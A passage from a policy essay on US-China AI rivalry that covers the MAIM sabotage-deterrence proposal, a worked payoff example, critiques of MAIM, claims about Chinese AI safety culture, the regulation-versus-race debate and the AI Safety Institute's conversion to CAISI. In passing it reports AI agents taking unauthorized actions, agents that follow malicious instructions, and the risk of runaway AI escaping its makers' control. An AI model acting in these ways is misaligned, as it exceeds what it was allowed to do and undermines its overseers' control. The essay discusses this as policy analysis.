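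### Three parts, and how the threat works

The strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

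An official committed to dominance politics could accept nearly all of that. The center's sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, promoted the package on those terms, and its director, Varun Krovi, said it would "ensure U.S. leadership". But the package addresses only the dangers from rival states, terrorists and runaway AI, and leaves out non-security harms.

Deterrence is the part of Superintelligence Strategy under which the United States would give something up. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoing mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

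If Chinese intelligence learned that an American company was using thousands of AI systems to design their successors, Chinese leaders would fear both the project's success and its failure. They would put little trust in American promises of good behavior, because China could not enforce them afterwards.

Rival states would probably find out about such a project in time. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers that give off too much heat to build underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also "remarkably lax", Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics.

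China could then respond in stages. Its agents might begin with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run to make the model worse. If that failed, China could mount open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks would give the Americans a chance to back down before anyone died.

American officials can foresee all this, so they do better not to bid for dominance if the attempt will probably end with a wrecked data center. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American sabotage. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presented the idea to general readers, the United States is the first country to threaten such cyberattacks, against a Chinese project. The op-ed also names Vladimir Putin as a possible saboteur, because Russia has little chance of building the technology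 first.

Hendrycks and colleagues believed that this standoff already existed in rough form, and wanted governments to make it safer by telling each other which projects they could not tolerate, building data centers away from cities, and not fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. In time governments would also accept inspections, which each side could use the threat of sabotage to demand.

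### A two-state example

A small example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Countries A and B each decide whether to race to build a superintelligence or hold back. Sole control of a superintelligence is worth 100 to a country. Control by its rival is worth 0, and so is a superintelligence that nobody controls. If both hold back, each gets 60. A country that races alone has an 80% chance of keeping control of what it builds, so racing alone is worth 80. If both race, haste lowers the winner's chance of keeping control to 60%. Each country is equally likely to win, so each gets 30.

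| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A races** | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

Without sabotage, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 30, when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose A races alone and B tries to sabotage the project. A successful attack leaves each country with 40, since A has lost its investment and both are in a crisis. If sabotage works 70% of the time, racing is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 to A, less than the 60 it gets by holding back, so A holds back. If sabotage works less than half the time, A does better by racing.

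B also has to be willing to attack. At a 70% success rate, an attack is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 to B, or 20 if the risk of war subtracts 8. That is still more than 0, so A has reason to believe the threat. A greater risk of war would make an attack more frightening for A, but it would also make B less likely to carry one out.

Secrecy can undermine deterrence. Suppose A can hide its project, which lowers its payoff by 5 but cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 30%. A's expected payoff from racing in secret is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 63, so A races. If hiding lowers the payoff by 10 instead, A gets only 58 and holds back.

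In the same example, B could also strike first when A has done nothing. Suppose B cannot tell whether A is racing, and A is about to move its chips underground, out of B's reach. Attacking now is worth 20 to B, whether or not A is racing. Waiting is worth 60 if A is harmless and 0 if A is racing. B therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that A is racing is above two-thirds. If B could attack just as effectively next month, it would do better to wait for proof.

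*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that the United States and China would have both.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, wrote one of the earliest critiques. They argued that a government that defies the threat loses, at worst, the AI programme it would have lost by giving in. In the example, A would then have 60 rather than 40 after a successful attack, and would do better by racing unless sabotage was certain to work.

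Hendrycks and Khoja have a fairly good answer. They would aim the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a government could comply and still have an AI programme. A government that insisted on a recursion would have to spend heavily on protecting it, which would slow the government down and reveal its intentions. But they also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence, which is a more modest claim than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

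The RAND researchers also doubted that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis was skeptical of cyberattacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides continued more slowly.

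Hendrycks and Khoja replied that AI projects are unusually exposed to sabotage for now, because the data centers are so large and only a few suppliers can make the best chips. Those facts make long delays plausible, but they do not show that sabotage could stop a determined government. That limitation matters more the longer the standoff has to last, and Hendrycks and Khoja hoped only that it would hold for some years, until governments had built something easier to verify.

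Another objection is that the victim could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney noted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja used nearly the same fact to argue instead that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, they wrote, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if that hint protects the grid, it might protect a data center too, a problem their reply leaves mostly unsolved.

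Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacks seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and a reliable ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja had a better answer to this objection. They pointed out that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than punishing an attack afterwards. A saboteur doesn't need to retaliate against anyone, and sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

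### Could anyone see the line?

AI research becomes more automated gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Abecassis expected governments to exploit this by "salami slicing", or moving forward in steps too small to justify an attack. He also found the argument circular, because a government needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets inspections by threatening to attack when the rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold argued more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on watching a rival's progress, which is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

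Hendrycks and Khoja drew their line at the recursion but argued that deterrence does not need a perfectly precise line. They said governments could keep discussing what they would tolerate, and could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far. Abecassis had warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years, which would leave time to act.

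This part of the reply has become less convincing because it relies on the difference between AI systems that help researchers and AI systems that replace them. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were writing that coding agents had a crucial role in AI engineering and that the feedback loop had arguably begun. A foreign intelligence service would now have to judge how much people still contributed to a rival's research. Hendrycks and Khoja also did not really resolve the circularity Abecassis pointed out, except by relying on ordinary spying until inspections begin.

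Abecassis suggested drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can see a chip factory far more easily than what a model is doing. But this line would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI, and few governments would accept that.

### Does MAIM calm the race or inflame it?

The RAND researchers thought the doctrine would make each side watch the other with near-paranoia and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this objection applied to races to superintelligence in general. They argued that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least replace improvised attacks with warnings and small first steps.

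They are right that MAIM did not create the temptation to strike first, but some of its recommendations are choices that would preserve it. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the basis of the system. MAIM also calls for both countries to keep their data centers vulnerable to attack.

That request conflicts with advice from others who use the security framing. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, because it would block foreign spying and make cyberattacks less effective. The Institute for Security and Technology had asked the White House to prepare for that level. A company may be able to protect a model from terrorists while leaving it exposed to the Chinese government,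 but it would be odd to ask its security staff to do so.

The risk also depends on how long the standoff lasts. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. Hendrycks and Khoja's case therefore depends on their hope of moving to verified agreements within some years.

Delaney roughly estimated the chance that deterrence would work. He gave a 70% chance that Chinese leaders would expect an American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, a 60% chance that they would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Although he judged each step more likely than not, multiplying these guesses gives only about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

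The first link may be the weakest. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the race keeps its nuclear deterrent. In the example, B might then get 30 by doing nothing, more than the 20 it gets by attacking. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who wrongly fear a first strike could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

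Mazarr's alternative also rests on doubts about a sudden leap to superintelligence. He expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment that gives one country control over the others. He proposes that Washington and Beijing watch each other closely, keep up technologically, make their societies harder to damage, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favor resilience over winning the race or restricting it.

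Mazarr would also hide, disperse and fortify American AI infrastructure. These measures are sensible protection if AI progress is gradual, but if a sudden leap is possible, China could see them as preparation for a secret breakout and might strike first. Mazarr and Hendrycks therefore disagree largely about how fast AI will improve as it approaches superintelligence, which Cold War history can't settle.

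### Reassurance instead of threats

Some critics accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still think that governments can avoid a race without threatening each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing would raise the risk of war, make loss of control more likely and endanger democracy at home. The last danger is the one MAIM does least about. An adaptation of their paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), explains that whoever controlled such a system would be stronger than the American armed forces, and Congress and the courts would have no way to restrain them. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which his center funds, so he published this argument as well as Arnold's.)

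Katzke and Futerman believe the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The example becomes a trust dilemma if leaders put the chance of losing control in a solo race at 50% instead of 20%. Racing alone is then worth 50, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and a country races only if it expects its rival to. On this view, even imperfect verification could be enough to sustain restraint, because neither side wants to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

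But leaders have to believe in the danger. If Chinese officials think loss of control is likely and American officials don't, China has a trust dilemma while the United States still wants to race. Reassurance from Beijing would not change that, but threats might. This is probably the best remaining argument for MAIM. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but they are unsure whether to recommend it, partly because better surveillance technology might make covert sabotage impossible.

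### What officials took from it

MAIM became the most widely debated security proposal from a safety group, and it reached readers well outside the movement. In *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, a Washington Examiner columnist explained it to conservatives at length but doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons.

Superintelligence Strategy had less effect on policy. The AI Action Plan's chip measures fit the nonproliferation part of the strategy, but many other groups had also asked for them. The plan conflicted with the deterrence part because it sought a lasting American lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a bid for dominance would invite attack.

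Rendall and colleagues quoted a September 2026 statement in which Trump was still describing AI as a winner-takes-all contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is the country most likely to provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described.

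## The argument that an AI catastrophe could come from China

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the danger of an accident in a rival's AI project gave both countries a reason to hold back. Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had a similar fear but concluded that the United States should pull further ahead. In *Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS published in April 2025, he argued that China has a weak safety culture and is unlikely to cooperate on AI's dangers, so outcompeting it might prevent more catastrophes than safety agreements would.

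Drexel studied competition with China and was not a typical safety advocate. He wrote that safety advocates might object to his conclusion. But accidents were among their central concerns, and he gave officials committed to US dominance in AI a way to take accidents seriously without slowing AI development.

### China's record

Most of the evidence comes from *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an article that Drexel wrote with a CNAS colleague, Hannah Kelley, for Foreign Affairs in May 2023. It opens with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War. The disaster began with a badly designed power reactor, at a time when people worried mostly about nuclear weapons, and officials made it worse by mishandling it. Drexel and Kelley feared that an AI accident in China could follow the same pattern.

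They had fairly near-term accidents in mind, such as a market crash or a cyberattack that spreads far beyond its target. As precedents, they cited events outside China. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars' worth of stocks. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, infected computers around the world. In a third case, drug researchers' AI system came up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

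Drexel and Kelley cited a 2022 Ipsos survey as evidence that people in China take AI's dangers too lightly. Nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley blamed censorship. They argued that Chinese officials suppress news of disasters, so the public can't demand reform and businesses have little reason to become more careful. They called this "disaster amnesia" and gave the example of the 2011 collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou, after which the authorities buried the wreckage. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) had published a similar criticism of the government's response at the time. But it also mentioned that an official Chinese news site had run an editorial on the railway's lack of emergency plans, so the censorship was not complete.

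Kelley conceded to Joe Webster in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that public optimism is weak evidence of what happens in AI laboratories. She put more weight on loose safety practices and the government's history of mismanaging crises.

China's handling of disease outbreaks is the strongest part of the case. Chinese officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. The government then spent $850 million on a public health system meant to prevent another cover-up. Even so, weeks passed between the first recorded COVID case in Wuhan and the government's admission, on 20 January 2020, that the virus could spread between people. By then seven million people had left the city.

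These cases are good evidence that Chinese officials might hide an AI accident until it had spread abroad. They are weaker evidence that accidents are more likely to start in China, because Drexel and Kelley collected failures without systematically comparing China's record with any other country's. Drexel and Kelley accepted that the United States also faced a high risk of damaging failures, since its companies build the most advanced systems. They responded to the objection that China was behind by arguing that its developers could steal or copy American models and strip out the safety features.

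Drexel repeated the claim in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), where he and Caleb Withers told national security officials that AI catastrophes had an "outsized likelihood" of originating in China.

### Newer evidence on Chinese models and rules

Researchers can now examine the models themselves. In *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, Remler (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which anyone can download. Agents built on models from one of these developers, DeepSeek, were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This finding is much better evidence than an opinion poll, but it concerns one developer and mainly shows that attackers can exploit its models more easily. That is closer to misuse than to the accidents that worried Drexel and Kelley.

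Remler also argues that China's AI rules are no substitute for safety. Developers must register their public AI products and pass a security assessment before launch, and since 2023 the rules have required generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". A 2025 government framework lists challenges to the social order among AI's safety risks. Remler concludes that the whole system is a tool of political control. Political control is probably its main purpose, but a government that already makes companies submit models for testing could also use the tests to look for dangerous capabilities.

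Several specialists on Chinese AI policy see more concern about safety in China than the CNAS writers do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the way Chinese AI experts and companies discussed safety had changed significantly over two years. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, discussed the same trend in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Its introduction calls the field there much more advanced than outsiders generally appreciate. In 2025, leading Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, though it faced substantial challenges at home (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

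A scholar at a Chinese state think tank used Drexel and Kelley's comparison in the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), arguing that developers of the most powerful models should publish safety reports and submit to outside testing so that the industry can avoid a "Chernobyl moment". The scholar also called for stricter thresholds for models that could help make biological weapons.

None of this proves that Chinese companies build their models carefully. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, warns that it is tempting to find hope in China's "apparent resolve" on AI governance. In 2023, Kelley wondered whether Chinese support for international standards was just for show. She also said that relatively few people in China were warning about AI, but that is no longer a fair description.

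The government's ambitions may also be less reckless than the "feverish sprint" to lead the world in AI by 2030 that Drexel and Kelley described. China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence, Yi-Ling Liu reported in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in May 2026. The strategy is mostly about getting industry to use AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build artificial general intelligence would require.

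### Go faster, or limit both sides

Drexel was least pessimistic about cooperation between the United States and China on catastrophic risks. CNAS rated the chances of cooperation "medium-low" for catastrophic risks, "low" for military norms and for genetic engineering, and "negligible" for the use of AI in state power. Drexel also acknowledged that the two governments had talked about catastrophic risks more than about anything else in AI.

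Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. An agreement to limit what the two countries themselves build would still have to be verified, which Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes as harder for AI than for missiles.

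Drexel's alternative was to get other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI. He also wanted American diplomats to talk less about risk, because many developing countries suspected that safety rules were meant to hold them back. If Chinese models are less safe, getting other countries to use American ones would reduce the harm Chinese models do abroad. But it would not make Chinese laboratories more careful. Drexel and Kelley had written in 2023 that countries trying to catch up usually take more risks than the leader. If that is right, a longer American lead could make Chinese developers more reckless.

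Even if a catastrophe is more likely to come from China than from the United States, taking customers from Chinese developers could raise the total risk. To use invented numbers, suppose that over some period Chinese projects have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and American projects have a 2% chance. Losing customers lowers the Chinese figure to 3%. But if American companies hurry and their figure rises to 4%, the total goes from about 6% to about 7%. An agreement that cut both original figures by a quarter would lower the total to about 4.5%, if both governments kept to it.

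Drexel would reply that China wouldn't keep to it, and that two equally matched rivals would cut more corners than a clear leader and a follower. He may be right about compliance, but the claim about equal rivals is more doubtful because it assumes the leader would use its advantage to be careful. *Promethean Rivalry* recommends extending the lead as far as possible and does not name a point at which the United States could slow down.

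People who shared Drexel's worry about accidents drew different conclusions from it, and Drexel's own recommendations changed over time. In April 2022, a CNAS (2022) commentary urged the United States and China to act together against AI accidents. In 2023, Drexel and Kelley recommended global safety standards, limits on the flow of research to China, monitoring of advanced laboratories around the world, and better safety work by American companies. In 2024, Drexel and Withers asked the government to support better testing of models and prepare for AI catastrophes that start abroad. "Decisive technical superiority" became the main recommendation only in 2025, three months after Trump had made dominance the national policy, though the timing does not show why Drexel changed emphasis.

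By 2026, Remler was complaining that Western researchers and regulators had concentrated on American developers, "inflating the risks of technology built under the rule of law". The six recommendations in *Red Lines* are mostly for testing Chinese models and sharing the results with allies, and none would restrict an American company. But Remler rejected the usual framing of AI as a race between the US and China, arguing that a Chinese model able to run a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not an American model is better.

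### How the China argument became an argument against rules

Politicians and companies made a simpler argument, that American rules would help China win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) defines it as the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any oversight could, so governments should win first and write the rules later.

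Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws might undermine national security, and Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Abiri also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the industry's most prominent voices on safety, who told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would only give power to adversaries.

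Officials have applied the same reasoning to loss of control. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's goals match those of the people using it. Safety advocates would normally treat a failure of alignment as a reason to stop, but Hegseth treated it as a risk worth taking to move faster.

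Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if the lead a country gains lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

On the first point, Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures somewhat overstate the convergence, because gaps on a test close when every good model nears the top score. But Chinese developers were still close behind a year later. Remler reports that GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, scored just below OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of the time on popular coding tests.

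Arbel and Tokson attribute this to how easily knowledge about AI leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Competitors can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic documented that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

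This is a serious problem for Drexel's position as well. If American discoveries reach Chinese laboratories within months, American companies that race ahead are also giving more powerful systems to the developers Drexel trusts least. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and practical experience. They also see a possible exception for AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, though they doubt such systems would improve fast enough to keep competitors from catching up.

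Racing can also weaken people in China who want AI rules. Liu reported in Transformer that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in summer 2025 said the opening line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Abiri suggests that China's government had already relaxed some of its rules for competitive reasons. In 2023 it dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept its controls on content.

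### What would safety rules cost?

Abiri's argument that rules need not slow companies down much relies partly on research into environmental regulation. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of AI regulation directly in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He considered the bills that safety advocates were then supporting, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These required large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

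Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might have to spend $25 million to do the same work. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told Alexander that delays and complexity would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

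The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If safety rules make each training run 2% more expensive, as Alexander estimated, the effective advantage falls to about 9.8 times. If the rules instead added 10%, five times that estimate, the advantage would still be about 9.1 times.

Chip exports affect the US lead over China far more than safety rules do. Alexander used projections by the think tank IFP of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if companies were allowed to sell advanced chips to China, about twice as much. Alexander therefore found it hard to believe officials such as David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who cited China to oppose safety rules but supported chip sales.

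Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objected that a company can't keep the cost of compliance separate from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees worked in its legal department, but he thought they slowed the business by much more than 2.5%. He added that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008. Alexander had also assumed that China's leaders did not believe in superintelligence, but Krishnan thought they could quickly change their minds.

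Krishnan did not measure the slowdown at Facebook either, but he was right that delay matters more than money. Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% rise in costs would shorten the lead by only about three to six days. If the rules delayed each new model by a month, the loss would be five to ten times as large. A month would still be a small part of the lead, but it could decide the outcome if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly enough. Krishnan concluded that the answer depends on the particular rule and on how fast AI develops, and he thought sensible safety work could help.

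Alexander's defense covers only safety rules. He contrasted them with Colorado's AI Act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check AI systems for discrimination. He thought this law could seriously hurt the US in its race with China, because it affects the many organizations that use AI and not just a few rich developers. Advocates who accept this argument protect their own proposals by conceding that rules on non-security harms might help China.

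### Did advocates help cause the race?

The idea of an AI race with China is older than safety advocates' national security arguments. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook was under pressure over privacy. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, warned on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies had the money and the motive to spread this message without help from safety groups.

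Officials using an argument that came from advocates would be one sign that the advocates had contributed. Drexel's argument is easy to recognize because it is about a Chinese accident, while the usual one is about a Chinese victory. None of the officials quoted by Abiri or by Arbel and Tokson used it to oppose regulation. It did reach conservative readers through a Washington Examiner column, *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, which endorsed Drexel's case for a clear American lead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites Drexel and Kelley when criticizing the use of a supposed arms race to discard established safety standards. But Drexel and Kelley had asked for more safety work in America, so the citation is better evidence of how critics read their article than of how officials used it.

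There is stronger evidence for the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022, because there is a record of people with safety concerns writing the policy themselves. According to Liu, WIRED traced much of the work to a few officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risks. One of the officials, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's article, and it paid for *Red Lines*. This is good evidence that people from the safety movement helped create the policy of holding China back, but not that they helped create the policy of deregulating American companies.

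The best test of whether advocates' warnings about China drove policy in 2025 is a decision on which advocates and companies disagreed. Many advocates wanted to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia wanted to sell them. If the warnings had driven policy, the Trump administration should have tightened export controls on chips. Instead, it repeatedly considered loosening them, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Showing that advocates influenced deregulation would require comparable evidence, such as an official who supported a safety rule, heard the argument about China from a safety group, and then changed sides.

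## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Companies mostly used the China argument against regulation, but in February 2025 safety advocates used it to defend the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models for the Commerce Department. The Trump administration seemed about to fire most of the institute's staff. The advocates argued that losing the institute would help China and leave the United States unable to detect new weapons risks.

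### The layoffs that did not happen

The first threat to the institute was a general staffing policy. On Trump's first day in office, the federal personnel agency suggested that departments consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and much easier to fire than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 19 February, news outlets reported that officials planned to fire as many as 500 of the about 3,400 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency.

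The institute had few protectors inside the administration. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Its staff had not been invited to the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

Meyer (2025) collected the first responses in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the government would save very little money and lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, mentioned neither China nor national security. She argued that closing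 the institute would not make American companies more competitive, and that somebody had to coordinate work on making AI tools safe and effective.

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* developed the argument at more length. Drexel and Kelley had used Chernobyl to describe an AI accident in China, but in this article the accident happens in the United States. The public turns against AI, politicians respond with heavy regulation, and China moves ahead while the rules hold American companies back. The article's precedent is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which one statistical analysis associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. On this view, an official who wants American dominance should fund testing at home, because a disaster would cost the industry far more than the tests do.

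Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defended the institute on narrower grounds. It recommended that the institute focus on "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety. It also called "safety" in the institute's name a misnomer, partly because the word reminded people of runaway AI, which Brookings dismissed as "science fantasy". This defence left out the danger that many safety advocates worried about most.

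The mass firing at the institute did not happen. In early March, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to pushback from Congress, support from technology companies and the expertise of the institute's staff. Axios also confirmed that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an unannounced agreement under Biden to work with the institute. By March 2025, Musk was leading the administration's cost-cutting campaign. The personnel agency, meanwhile, had added a paragraph to its memo explaining that it was not ordering anyone to fire probationary staff.

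### Lutnick's statement

In early March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent a new agreement to the outside scientists who worked with it. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST used the agreement to tell them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" of voluntary standards, like the one the government used for cybersecurity. But in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national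 security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Lutnick's statement was awkward for advocates who had spent months restating safety concerns as security concerns, because the cabinet member in charge of the institute was now describing security as a pretext for regulation. He gave no example, but he is very unlikely to have meant the institute's tests, which companies joined voluntarily. Biden's reporting requirement fits his description better, since it was based on a national defense law, but Trump had already revoked it in January.

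In the next sentence Lutnick promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". He apparently objected to national security as a reason for restricting American companies, but not as a reason for testing their products. The White House made the same distinction seven weeks later in the AI Action Plan.

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other dangers, but "demonstrable" restricts which ones qualify. In mid-2025, testers could demonstrate that a model found software flaws or answered questions about a toxin, but not that a future model would escape its makers' control. Anyone who wanted CAISI to work on loss of control therefore first had to show that the risk already existed. That became easier in 2026, when companies reported AI agents taking unauthorized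 actions.

### The old and new mandates

Several documents set out the institute's earlier mandate. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary by the body that coordinates American technical standards, describes a mission covering national security, public safety and individual rights. When it announced that strategy, the U.S. Department of Commerce also said it hoped that societies that uphold human rights would write the world's rules for AI. Biden's October 2024 memorandum added more specific testing duties. The table compares these documents, and what the institute did under them, with Lutnick's instructions.

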